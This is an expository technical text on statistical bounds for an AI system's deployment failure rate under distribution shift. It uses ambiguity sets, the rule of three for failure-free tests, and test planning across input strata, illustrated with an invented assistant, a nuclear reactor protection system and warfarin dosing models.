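The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is an event, so if the distance is at most d,

$$p - d \le R_Q \le p + d$$

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, apply this argument to detectors of AI-written text. If a detector's false-alert rate is at most a on a reference population of human documents, it is at most a + d on a population within distance d.

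They add that the result is a numerical guarantee only if somebody can justify a bound on d, and that a small deployment sample can't do this when the documents may be of any kind. For example, two samples of long prompts from the same distribution will have hardly any prompts in common, and two samples from distributions that don't overlap will have none, so it is hard to tell the cases apart without further assumptions. Sorting the prompts into strata makes a distance measurable, but merging inputs can't increase the distance, so the assessor gets only a lower limit on d when the guarantee needs an upper limit.

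Peter Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, is more specific. A share 1 − e of the inputs still follows P, and the remaining share e follows some distribution H about which the assessor assumes nothing:

$$Q = (1-e)P + eH, \qquad (1-e)p \le R_Q \le (1-e)p + e$$

The system never fails on inputs from H at the lower end of the interval and always fails on them at the upper end. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that contaminating a share e of the data moves the distribution by at most e in total variation. The contamination set is therefore smaller than the total variation set of size e, and the resulting intervals differ mainly at the lower end. With p = 0.0001 and e = 0.01, the lower rate is 0.000099 under contamination and 0 under total variation. An assessor can defend a value of e if it corresponds to something countable, such as the share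 of traffic from an untested integration.

### Subpopulations and density ratios

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every Q that is a subpopulation of the test distribution with a share of at least α. This means that P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some other distribution Q′. The failures within Q are among the failures within P, so aR_Q ≤ p, and the upper rate is

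$$\min\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\, 1\right)$$

The lower rate is 0 whenever p is at most 1 − α, because some subpopulation of the required size then contains no failures.

α has the advantage that people outside statistics can discuss it. Li and colleagues suggest choosing it from first principles, for example by requiring good performance on every subpopulation that makes up 20% of the data, or by looking at a proxy group. Suppose a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin should work for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest such group makes up 5% of their data, so α = 5%. The assessor can also work backwards from the tolerable rate to the smallest α that keeps the bound within it. With the assistant's test average of 0.00028 and a tolerable rate of 0.001, that α is 0.28. The guarantee then covers only subpopulations that make up at least 28% of the test distribution, so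 it doesn't cover tool tasks on their own, which make up 1%.

The bound p/α allows the worst subpopulation to consist of individually chosen failures. Li and colleagues prevent this by letting the assessor define subpopulations by chosen attributes. If the stratum is the only attribute, the assistant's worst 5% consists of all the tool tasks plus medical and legal questions amounting to 4% of the test. Its failure rate is 0.0028, half of p/α. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) also hold the distribution of some attributes fixed while others shift. This lets them evaluate how a diagnostic model would perform if clinicians ordered tests differently for the same population of patients.

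No input can be more than 1/α times as frequent in a subpopulation of share α as in the whole, so the subpopulation set is the set of distributions whose density ratio to the whole is at most 1/α. Some assessors will also want a lower limit on the ratio, so that no tested kind of input disappears. In an example from *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022), where a chosen Γ sets both limits, a kind of case that makes up a quarter of the sample may make up between 1/(4Γ) and Γ/4 of the target population.

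To derive the bounds, let w = dQ/dP be the density ratio and suppose that 1/L ≤ w ≤ L. The failure rate in deployment is R_Q = E_P[wF], where F is the failure indicator. As w is at most L on the failures, R_Q ≤ Lp. As w is at least 1/L on the other inputs, 1 − R_Q ≥ (1 − p)/L. Together,

$$R_Q \le \min\left(Lp,\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{L}\right)$$

and Lp is the smaller of the two when p ≤ 1/(L + 1). Exchanging the roles of failures and successes gives the lower bound, which is p/L for small p. A distribution that makes every failure L times as frequent and every other input slightly and evenly rarer attains the upper bound. With p = 0.0001 and L = 5, the other inputs need to become only 0.04% rarer, which usage logs would hardly reveal.

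The usual evidence for L comes from comparing each stratum's share of the test with its share of the logs. The assistant's tool tasks could become fifteen times as frequent as in the test, so L must be at least 15. It may have to be larger, because some kinds of tool task could increase by a larger factor than tool tasks as a whole. Any finite L also excludes inputs that the test could never have produced. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of data from an emergency department, which cannot show how a model handles events that occur only in intensive care.

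### Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets

A bound on a φ-divergence limits an average over the density ratios w instead of the largest ratio, so a few inputs can become much more frequent. The divergence is E_P[φ(w)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The chi-square divergence uses φ(w) = (w − 1)², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(w) = w ln w.

One argument gives the bound for both. Let x be the failure rate under Q. Replace w by its average over the failures, x/p, and by its average over the other inputs, (1 − x)/(1 − p). The failure rate stays at x, and because φ is convex, the divergence doesn't increase. A set of radius r therefore contains a distribution with failure rate x exactly when

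$$p\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-x}{1-p}\right) \le r$$

For the chi-square divergence, the left side is (x − p)²/p + (x − p)²/(1 − p), which equals (x − p)²/(p(1 − p)). So

$$p - \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)} \;\le\; R_Q \;\le\; p + \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$$

with 0 and 1 again as the outer limits. A result in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* extends this to quantities other than failure indicators: the expected cost of a task, for instance, can rise by at most √r times the standard deviation of the cost under P.

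For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the upper rate is the solution above p of

$$x \ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} = r$$

which has no closed form but takes a computer a moment to find. In finance this upper expectation has the name entropic value-at-risk, and *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) proves that the corresponding measures for other divergences are coherent too.

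A radius of 0.1 is hard to justify for either divergence. Li and colleagues object that sets of this kind follow mathematical convenience and are often difficult to interpret. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, define the chi-square divergence with an extra factor of one half, so a radius of 0.1 on their scale is 0.2 on the scale used here. With p = 0.0001, that raises the upper rate from 0.0033 to 0.0046. The upper rate also depends on the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the same p, a limit of 0.1 on the divergence of Q from P gives an upper rate of 0.0226, while the same limit on the divergence of P from Q gives 0.096.

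### Shifts that add and shifts that multiply

The following table gives the upper rates for a system with p = 0.0001 and for one that fails a hundred times less often.

| Set | Size | Upper failure rate | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | d = 0.01 | p + d | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Contamination | e = 0.01 | (1 − e)p + e | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Kullback–Leibler | r = 0.1 | Root of the equation | 0.0226 | 0.0119 |
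| Chi-square | r = 0.1 | p + √(rp(1 − p)) | 0.0033 | 0.00032 |
| Subpopulations | α = 0.2 | p/α | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Density ratio | L = 5 | Lp | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |

Making the system a hundred times more reliable lowers the upper rate a hundredfold only if the assessor caps the density ratio. Under total variation or contamination, the upper rate barely changes because it cannot fall below d or e, respectively. The chi-square bound falls about tenfold because it scales roughly with the square root of p, and the Kullback–Leibler bound falls by less than half.

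The choice of set determines what testing can achieve. Mandap and colleagues calculate that 2,995 independent trials without a failure are enough to put a failure rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the assessor wants the same assurance for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of P, the failure rate under P must be below 0.0002, which takes 14,978 trials without a failure, about five times as many. If 1% of the traffic could be anything, no number of passed tests will bring the upper failure rate below 0.01.

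*Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) describes the same difference in terms of betting. In the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse racing, a bookmaker multiplies the fair price of each bet by a constant greater than 1. With 1/α as the constant, this is the subpopulation bound. The price goes to zero as the event's probability does, so a bookmaker with a fixed cost for every bet would lose money on very unlikely events at these prices. The paper therefore studies models that add a constant to the price, which keeps the price above that constant however unlikely the event is.

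The argument for using the additive sets in a safety claim is that their floor represents a real possibility. If nobody has tested the kind of input that makes up 1% of the traffic, the system may fail on all of it. A cap on the density ratio removes the floor by assuming that everything in deployment had a reasonable chance of appearing in the test. In Kaur's construction, the system fails on exactly the inputs that P almost never produces, so p is nearly 0, and so is Lp for any moderate L, yet the deployed system nearly always fails. A moderate L excludes that case by assumption, and no test result supports the exclusion. The argument against the additive sets is that they give nearly the same answer for a mediocre system as for an excellent one, so they are little help in choosing between the two.

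The floor is lower if the assessor knows something about the inputs that may become more common. Suppose the total variation limit of 0.01 applies to the assistant's stratum shares, and the mix of inputs within each stratum stays the same. The worst change moves 1% of the traffic from routine questions to tool tasks, which adds 0.01 × 0.0099 = 0.000099 to the failure rate instead of 0.01. Fixing the system's faults on tool tasks would make this increase even smaller.

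Researchers who study rare, large losses face the same problem. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) calculates how much Wasserstein and polynomial-divergence sets inflate the worst-case risk as the assessor considers rarer losses. It then constructs a set for which the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the risk under the true distribution.

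### Equal radii and unequal shifts

The sizes in the table are not on a common scale, and the set with the highest upper rate need not allow the largest shift. Jung and Kang calculate how far a subpopulation can lie from the whole population under several divergences. For a subpopulation that makes up a share α of the whole, the limits are 1 − α in total variation, −ln α in Kullback–Leibler divergence and (1 − α)/α in chi-square divergence as defined here. With α = 0.2, these are 0.8, 1.61 and 4. The subpopulation set therefore allows much larger shifts than the total variation set of size 0.01 or the divergence sets of radius 0.1, but gives a much lower upper rate.

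To compare the sets fairly, we can enlarge each one until it just contains the same distribution. In the next table, that distribution is the assistant's worst profile, (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), with the mix within each stratum unchanged. The test average is 0.00028.

| Set | Size needed to contain the profile | Upper failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges for the shares | As stated | 0.00172 |
| Density ratio | L = 15 | 0.0042 |
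| Subpopulations | α = 0.067 | 0.0042 |
| Chi-square | r = 2.04 | 0.024 |
| Kullback–Leibler | r = 0.31 | 0.068 |
| Total variation | d = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contamination | e = 0.22 | 0.22 |

Under the profile, the failure rate is 0.00172, so any excess over that comes from the other distributions in each set. A total variation set large enough to let 20% of the traffic change strata also lets that 20% consist entirely of failures, which the ranges for the shares were not meant to allow. An assessor who converts a description of a plausible change in use into a single radius loses most of the information in that description.

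If the radius is too small, the bound can be too optimistic. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) studies how many people a policy harms, and shows in simulations that a bound estimated on one population can be too optimistic for another. Allowing for a divergence between the populations makes the bound valid again, provided that the radius matches the size of the actual shift.

### Distances between inputs

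Unlike the divergences above, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar different inputs are. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a grain takes more effort the further it goes. A Wasserstein set contains every Q whose distance from the test distribution is at most some limit. These distributions can include inputs that the test could never have produced, as long as they are close to inputs it could have produced. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this use of the data's geometry as a main attraction of such sets.

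An adversary would raise the failure rate the most by using the budget on the passing inputs closest to a failure. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) shows that, under mild conditions, the worst-case probability of an event equals the probability under P of a larger event, which consists of the original event and everything within a certain distance of it. The upper failure rate therefore depends on p, the budget, and how much probability lies near failures.

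Suppose p = 0.0001 and the budget is 0.001. If every passing input is at distance 1 from the nearest failure, the adversary can turn at most 0.1% of the inputs into failures, and the upper rate is 0.0011. Suppose instead that 5% of the inputs are passing inputs at distance 0.01 from a failure. Moving all of them uses 0.0005 of the budget, the adversary can move another 0.05% with the rest, and the upper rate is 0.0506. The two systems would do equally well on an ordinary test, so testers would have to search near the inputs that each system handles correctly to tell them apart.

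For some losses, a simpler bound avoids this search. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) bounds the worst-case expected loss by the ordinary expected loss plus a term that depends on the radius and on how steeply the loss can change between nearby inputs. A failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound is useless if failing and passing inputs can be arbitrarily close.

A Wasserstein set is harder to choose for text because no distance between prompts is obviously right. One option is to count the words that must be changed to turn one prompt into another. Two different prompts are then at least one change apart, so the upper rate is at most p plus the budget. But real prompts typically differ from test prompts by many words, so a realistic budget is greater than 1 and the bound is uninformative. Another option is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which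 language models represent text. Prompts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings, so a request to delete the temporary files is probably close to a request to delete all the files, even though an assistant with tools might handle only one of them safely. To use a Wasserstein set for text, an assessor has to show that the system behaves similarly on prompts that are close together, which is much of what the evaluation was meant to find out.

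The budget is also hard to choose. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists several methods, including statistical inequalities, validation on held-out data, and treating the budget as a design parameter. The inequalities account only for sampling error, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how far a future deployment distribution will be from the test distribution.

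### A procedure for choosing a set

These considerations favour starting with the changes that could occur in use and giving each its own limit. Ranges can describe changes in the stratum shares. A cap L_k on the density ratio within stratum k can describe changes in the mix of inputs there, and a share e can stand for inputs unlike anything in the test. The upper failure rate is then

$$(1-e)\,\max_q \sum_k q_k \min(1,\, L_k r_k) + e$$

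where q runs over the permitted profiles. An assessor could proceed as follows.

1. Divide the inputs into strata within which the system's failure rate is as even as possible. Give each share a range, and record the evidence for both ends of it, such as logs, a contract or a quota.

2. Decide how far the mix within each stratum could change. If the hardest kinds of tool task could become three times as common among tool tasks, then L_k = 3 there. The assistant's failure rate on tool tasks could reach 0.03, and its upper rate would rise from 0.00172 to 0.00472.

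3. Estimate the share of inputs that have no counterpart in the test, and count them all as failures unless there is separate evidence about them. Suppose the tolerable rate is 0.002 and the upper rate for all other inputs is 0.00172. Then e can be at most 0.00028, or about one task in 3,600. The developer might have to enforce this limit by detecting unfamiliar tasks and passing them to a person.

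4. If a pilot has supplied inputs from real use, use them to narrow the set, even if nobody has judged the system's answers to them. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this by drawing a second set around the distribution that combines the new inputs with the behaviour observed in the original data. They then keep only the distributions that belong to both sets. They stress that the unlabelled inputs cannot confirm that the true distribution is among those that remain.

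5. Fix the set before looking at the failure counts. Otherwise an assessor under pressure to approve a release can shrink it until the claim passes. Records of how much use changed after earlier releases are a further check on its width.

6. Calculate the interval, and then how far each limit could move before the decision changed. With a tolerable rate of 0.002, no unfamiliar inputs and an unchanged mix in the other strata, the assistant's L_k for tool tasks can be at most 1.19. A change in the mix of tool tasks that raised their failure rate by a fifth would be enough to defeat the claim, so this is the limit for which the assessor most needs evidence.

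## Computing the upper bound from a finite test set

So far, we have assumed that the failure rate in each stratum is known. In practice, an assessor has only a finite test set, and a good system may pass every test in it. The upper bound must therefore allow for both a deployment profile that differs from the test set and failures that the test missed by chance. If the assessor can name the strata in advance, a short formula covers both. Otherwise, they must estimate the worst subpopulation from the test results, which requires a fair number of failures or a graded score.

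### The rule of three

A system with failure rate r passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit after a clean test is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This approximation is called the rule of three. By this rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.001. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses limits of this kind to decide whether software may process financial documents automatically. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about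 the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 as the number of tests without a failure needed for a bound of 0.001.

The more familiar interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails when a test records no failures. The estimated rate and the sample variance are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that no valid bound can have zero width in this case, because a system whose failure rate is above the safety threshold can produce the same sample. Medical researchers had the same problem with trials that recorded no adverse events. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing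 no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

### Several strata

Suppose the testers run n_k tests in stratum k and see no failure in any stratum. If the true failure rates are r_k, the probability of this result is

$$\prod_k (1-r_k)^{n_k} \le \exp\left(-\sum_k n_k r_k\right)$$

The assessor keeps every combination of rates that gives a clean test a probability of at least 5%. All of these satisfy Σ n_k r_k ≤ 3, which means that the testers should have expected no more than three failures. For a deployment profile with shares q_k, the upper limit is therefore at most the solution of

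$$\max_r \sum_k q_k r_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k n_k r_k \le 3, \quad r_k \ge 0$$

We can treat the three expected failures as a budget. Spending all of it on stratum k allows a failure rate of 3/n_k there, which adds 3q_k/n_k to the overall rate. The maximum comes from spending the whole budget where that amount is largest:

$$R_Q \le 3 \max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k}$$

If the testers drew N inputs in the test shares p_k, then n_k = Np_k and the bound becomes

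$$R_Q \le \frac{3}{N} \max_k \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This is the rule of three multiplied by the largest density ratio between deployment and testing.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, obtained this result for the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. The testers of one such system, at the Sizewell B power station in England, ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure rate of 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo did not assume, as the usual calculation in the international standard IEC 61508 does, that demands in operation have the same distribution as those in the test.

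Their numerical example has five classes of demand and 3,000 tests with no failures, of which only six are in the rarest class. If the operational profile matches the test set, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the density ratio is 51 and the formula gives a limit of 0.0509. The exact limit, without the exponential approximation, is 0.0401. The approximation always overstates the limit, and the error is large here only because the rarest class has so few tests.

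If a stratum has fewer than three tests, the formula allows it a failure rate above 1. The assessor should then count every input in that stratum as a failure and assign the rest of the budget to the stratum with the next-highest ratio. A stratum with no tests adds its whole share to the bound, as inputs with no counterpart in the test did when we chose the set.

The density ratio can also be read as a reduction in the number of tests that count. Suppose the assistant has passed 10,000 tests in the original shares and its deployment profile is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The largest ratio is 15, so the 10,000 tests count as only 10,000/15, or about 667, tests drawn from the new profile. Those 667 include all 100 tool tasks, but only 467 of the 9,000 routine questions and 100 of the 900 medical and legal ones. Other researchers had already suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and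 Bishop and Povyakalo justified this in terms of confidence limits.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger can give too low a limit because it averages the ratios q_k/n_k, weighted by the shares q_k, instead of taking the largest. For the assistant's 10,000 tests it gives 0.0009, while the largest ratio gives 0.0045. A system that fails on 2.9% of tool tasks and on nothing else has a failure rate of 0.00435 in use, but it would pass all 100 tool tasks in the test set slightly more than 5% of the time, so 0.0009 is too low for a 95% limit. Bishop and Povyakalo found that Ehrenberger's formula also gave a limit several times too low in their own example.

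### Planning the test for an uncertain profile

The condition Σ n_k r_k ≤ 3 doesn't mention the profile, so the same 95% confidence covers every profile at once. An assessor with an ambiguity set can take the largest bound over the set without weakening the confidence statement. If u_k is the highest share that the set allows for stratum k, then

$$\overline{R} \le 3 \max_k \frac{u_k}{n_k}$$

We need at least 3,000u_k tests without a failure in each stratum k to show that the failure rate is within the tolerable rate of 0.001, where u_k is the upper end of the stratum's range. For the assistant, these upper ends are 0.95, 0.20 and 0.15. The table compares test plans that all give a limit of 0.001 if nothing fails.

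| Test plan | Routine questions | Medical and legal questions | Tasks with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile known to be (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 2,100 | 450 | 450 | 3,000 |
| Ranges known, tests in proportion to the upper shares | 2,850 | 600 | 450 | 3,900 |
| Nothing known about the shares | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Ranges known, tests in the original shares | 40,500 | 4,050 | 450 | 45,000 |

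Testers who don't know the profile need 900 extra tests if they plan for that uncertainty and 42,000 if they don't. Both plans that use the ranges contain 450 tool tasks, the number the assistant needs to pass. A tester who draws inputs in the original shares finds, on average, only one tool task in every hundred inputs.

A planned test set needs 3,000 clean tests multiplied by the sum of the upper shares, and that sum is 1.30 here. The sum is larger when there are many strata and the assessor knows little about each. Fifty strata that could each reach 10% of the traffic have a sum of 5 and need 15,000 clean tests. But strata that are certain to remain rare add little. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that guaranteeing at least five tests in each of 50 very rare classes would take no more than 250 tests beyond the 4,600 needed for a rate of 0.001 at 99% confidence. The original limit then holds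 as long as no class exceeds its expected share by more than its extra tests divided by the planned total.

A developer who has already tested in the wrong proportions can usually correct this with relatively few extra tests. After 10,000 tests in the original shares without a failure, the assistant's limit over its ranges is 0.0045. Passing another 350 tool tasks would lower it to 0.001, whereas passing another 10,000 tests in the original shares would only halve it. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests in the rarest class reduce the worst-case limit from 0.0401 to about 0.0023, and 300 extra in every class bring it back to 0.001.

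The calculation no longer uses the lower ends of the ranges or any information about which shares can be high together. When the failure rates were known, excluding the profile with 15% tool tasks and 15% medical and legal questions lowered the assistant's upper rate from 0.00172 to 0.001621. After a clean test, the same exclusion does not change the upper bound, because the worst case puts all the failures into one stratum and only that stratum's highest share matters.

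Computing a separate limit for each stratum and adding them up gives a valid bound, but a looser one than necessary. To keep 95% confidence in all three limits together, the assessor has to allow each an error probability of only 5%/3, which raises the 3 in the formula to 4.1. With the 3,900 planned tests, the upper rate under the worst profile is then 0.0034, over three times the joint bound. The bound is this loose because separate limits allow every stratum to be near its worst at the same time. A system that bad in every stratum would have produced about twelve failures in the test, so a test with no failures practically rules it out.

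The formula also covers changes in the mix of inputs within a stratum. If the density ratio within stratum k can be as high as L_k, the stratum needs L_k times as many tests. For example, allowing the hardest tool tasks to become three times as common raises the number of tests on tool tasks from 450 to 1,350 and the total from 3,900 to 4,800.

Testing tool tasks more often than users send them is a simple form of importance sampling, which Zhao recommends for failure-prone cases as long as testers reweight the results. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, take the idea further for ordinary programs. In their example of a safety monitor, an automated solver proves that the program is correct on all inputs below 50, so the remaining tests can all go to inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. Each of those tests is 176 times as informative as one drawn from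 the whole distribution. Nobody can produce such a proof for a language model's answers, but ordinary code may handle some strata. If a verified lookup table answered all routine questions, the developer could skip the 2,850 tests planned for them.

The best way to divide the tests also depends on how failures combine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies AI agents whose risk arises over a sequence of milestones. For rare risks, the most efficient audits in its model divide their samples almost equally among the milestones that matter. For the assistant, each failed task counts once, whatever its stratum, so the upper shares determine the allocation.

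### The chance that a good system passes

The invented assistant would probably fail the planned test. With its failure rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, it would fail 5.4 of the 3,900 tests on average and has only a 0.4% chance of passing them all. It should fail, because its upper failure rate of 0.00172 exceeds the tolerable rate of 0.001.

The test is also hard on much better systems. If every failure rate were ten times lower, the upper rate would be 0.000172, well within the limit, but the chance of a clean test would be only 58%. A developer who wants better odds can plan a larger test that permits a failure. When the tests are in proportion to the upper shares, so that n_k = cu_k for some number c, every profile in the set satisfies

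$$R_Q \le \sum_k u_k r_k = \frac{1}{c}\sum_k n_k r_k$$

The last sum is the expected number of failures in the test, so the total number observed is enough to bound it. The 95% upper limit on that expected number is 3.0 after no failures, 4.74 after one and 6.30 after two. To permit one failure and still establish a bound of 0.001, c must be 4,740, which requires about 6,170 tests. The improved system would pass this longer test 79% of the time.

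The developer has to choose the test size and the permitted number of failures before testing starts. An unacceptable system with a 5% chance of passing one attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts, so a report that mentions only the successful attempt is misleading. A system repaired after a failure is a new system, and in the nuclear practice that Bishop and Povyakalo describe, testing then starts over.

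A clean result is also weaker evidence than readers may infer from the limit. Kaur compares how likely a clean test is under two failure rates. With 520 prompts, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 is 0.77 times as likely to pass as one with half that rate, so passing hardly distinguishes the two. With 3,000 prompts the ratio is 0.22, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence for the lower rate. An assessor who can defend prior beliefs about the system can combine them with this evidence using Bayesian methods.

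### What the limit assumes

The calculation requires independent tests, which are easier to arrange for a reactor than for a language model. A reactor's protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test can begin from the same state. But prompts written from the same template tend to share whatever makes them easy or hard. Suppose the 450 tool tasks are 45 tasks in ten wordings each, and the assistant always passes or fails all ten wordings of a task together. The testers then have 45 independent results, and the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

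The upper bound also requires an oracle that recognises every failure. This is fairly simple for the reactor, because each simulated incident should cause a shutdown. If an oracle catches each failure with probability d, we have to divide the bound by d. An oracle that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the assistant's bound to 0.002, and getting back to 0.001 would take 7,800 clean tests. This correction doesn't help if the oracle always misses a particular type of failure, such as a plausible but invented legal citation, because we can't estimate how often that type occurs from any number of clean tests.

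Within each stratum, either testers must draw inputs with the same frequencies as users will send them, or every input must have the same failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes dividing an AI system's inputs until the second condition is likely to hold in each stratum, with obstacle detection for trains as the main example. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The failure rate is plainly not equal across a stratum of tool tasks that includes both looking up the weather and reorganising a company's files, and testers who find the weather lookups easier to script will tend to overrepresent them.

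The upper shares must also be right, and they have sampling error if they come from a finite sample of usage logs. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the whole claim could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the shares and 2.5% in the test. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7, which means 23% more tests. The rule of three also applies to the logs. If the assessor names a kind of input beforehand and it never occurs in 3,000 independently sampled log entries, its share is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* constructs limits on the largest share of any unseen category, which are more suitable when nobody has listed the possible kinds.

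Bishop and colleagues point out that doubts about such assumptions reduce an assessor's confidence in the claim, and that this effect is usually harder to quantify than the effect of a limited number of tests. So the 95% accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the oracle is poor or the strata are badly drawn.

### Estimating the worst subpopulation

All of this requires the assessor to have named the strata. Sometimes the assessor can only list attributes of the inputs, such as a patient's age, race and medical history, without knowing which combinations lead to bad outputs. Li and colleagues show how to use test results to estimate W_α in such cases, where W_α is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the inputs. The loss can be any measure of how bad an output is, including a failure indicator.

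Let Z be the attributes and μ(Z) the conditional risk, which is the average loss over inputs with those attributes. Searching through every possible subpopulation directly would be hopeless, but there is an equivalent problem with a single unknown number η:

$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} E_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why this works, recall that a subpopulation of share α can make no input more than 1/α times as frequent. If w is its density ratio, its average loss is

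$$E_P[w\mu] = \eta + E_P[w(\mu-\eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}E_P[(\mu-\eta)_+]$$

So every choice of η gives an upper bound. The bound is exact when η is the cut-off that separates the worst α of the inputs from the rest. For the assistant, with the stratum as the only attribute and α = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.001, the failure rate on medical and legal questions. Only tool tasks have a higher rate, by 0.009, and they make up 1% of the test set. The bound is then 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.009)/0.05 = 0.0028, the same rate we found earlier by filling the worst 5% by hand. Choosing η = 0 gives the looser bound p/α = 0.0056.

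Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, because a test shows whether the system failed on one 70-year-old patient with a given history, not how often it fails on such patients. Li and colleagues therefore train a regression model to predict the loss from the attributes. They train it on one part of the test data and calculate the worst-case average on another, then swap the parts and average the results. This prevents noise in the regression's training data from being treated as a subpopulation on which the system performs badly.

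Putting the predicted risks straight into the formula gives a plug-in estimate. Errors in the regression can easily make this estimate too low. Regression methods often smooth their predictions, which moves the predicted risk of a small, high-risk group towards that of its neighbours. Suppose the regression predicts a failure rate of 0.006 for the assistant's tool tasks instead of the true 0.01 and gets the other strata right. The plug-in estimate for the worst 5% is then 0.002 instead of 0.0028.

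To correct this, Li and colleagues take the group that the regression predicts to be worst, compare its actual losses with the predictions, and add the average difference to the estimate. Tool tasks make up a fifth of the assistant's worst 5%, and the regression understates their failure rate by 0.004, so the correction is 0.0008 and the estimate returns to 0.0028. Apart from small differences in where the cut-off falls, the corrected estimate is the average observed loss in the group predicted to be worst.

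The regression therefore has to find the right group, but it needn't predict that group's risk accurately. If it ranked tool tasks below medical and legal questions, it would pick the wrong 5%, and the correction could not recover the missing failures. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such errors become negligible in large samples. The corrected estimate then has an ordinary confidence interval whose width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, even if the regression improves more slowly. The error bounds for finite samples grow in proportion to 1/α, so small subpopulations require much more data. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who published a similar estimator, also warn that smoothing can lead to an underestimate when the subpopulation is small. Li and colleagues argue that this rival estimator is not properly corrected, because it treats the cut-off as a separate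 quantity to be estimated.

The choice of attributes determines how pessimistic the result is. Adding attributes to Z can bring the result closer to the bound p/α, whereas a single coarse attribute averages groups with high failure rates together with others. An assessor should therefore include the attributes whose mix could realistically change in deployment. Leaving one out means assuming that its mix stays the same among inputs with equal values of the others.

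Li and colleagues write α* for the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, and call it a certificate of robustness. For the assistant and a tolerable failure rate of 0.001, α* is 0.28 without any attributes and 0.20 when the stratum is the only attribute. In the second case, the worst 20% of the test consists of all the tool tasks, all the medical and legal questions and some routine questions, and its failure rate is exactly 0.001.

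### Drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues tried the method on two prediction problems. The models are older and much narrower than today's language models, but the results show what an assessor can learn from the method.

The first problem was to predict the right dose of warfarin, which can differ between patients by a factor of ten. The data covered 4,788 patients, and the attributes were all the recorded features, including genetic markers and other medication. Earlier work had found that a simple linear model was as accurate on average as more complicated ones, but had left open whether it did worse on unusual patients. Li and colleagues found that it matched the alternatives even on the worst 5%, which is an argument for using the simpler model. But for all four models they compared, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, which comparing the models' averages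 would not have revealed.

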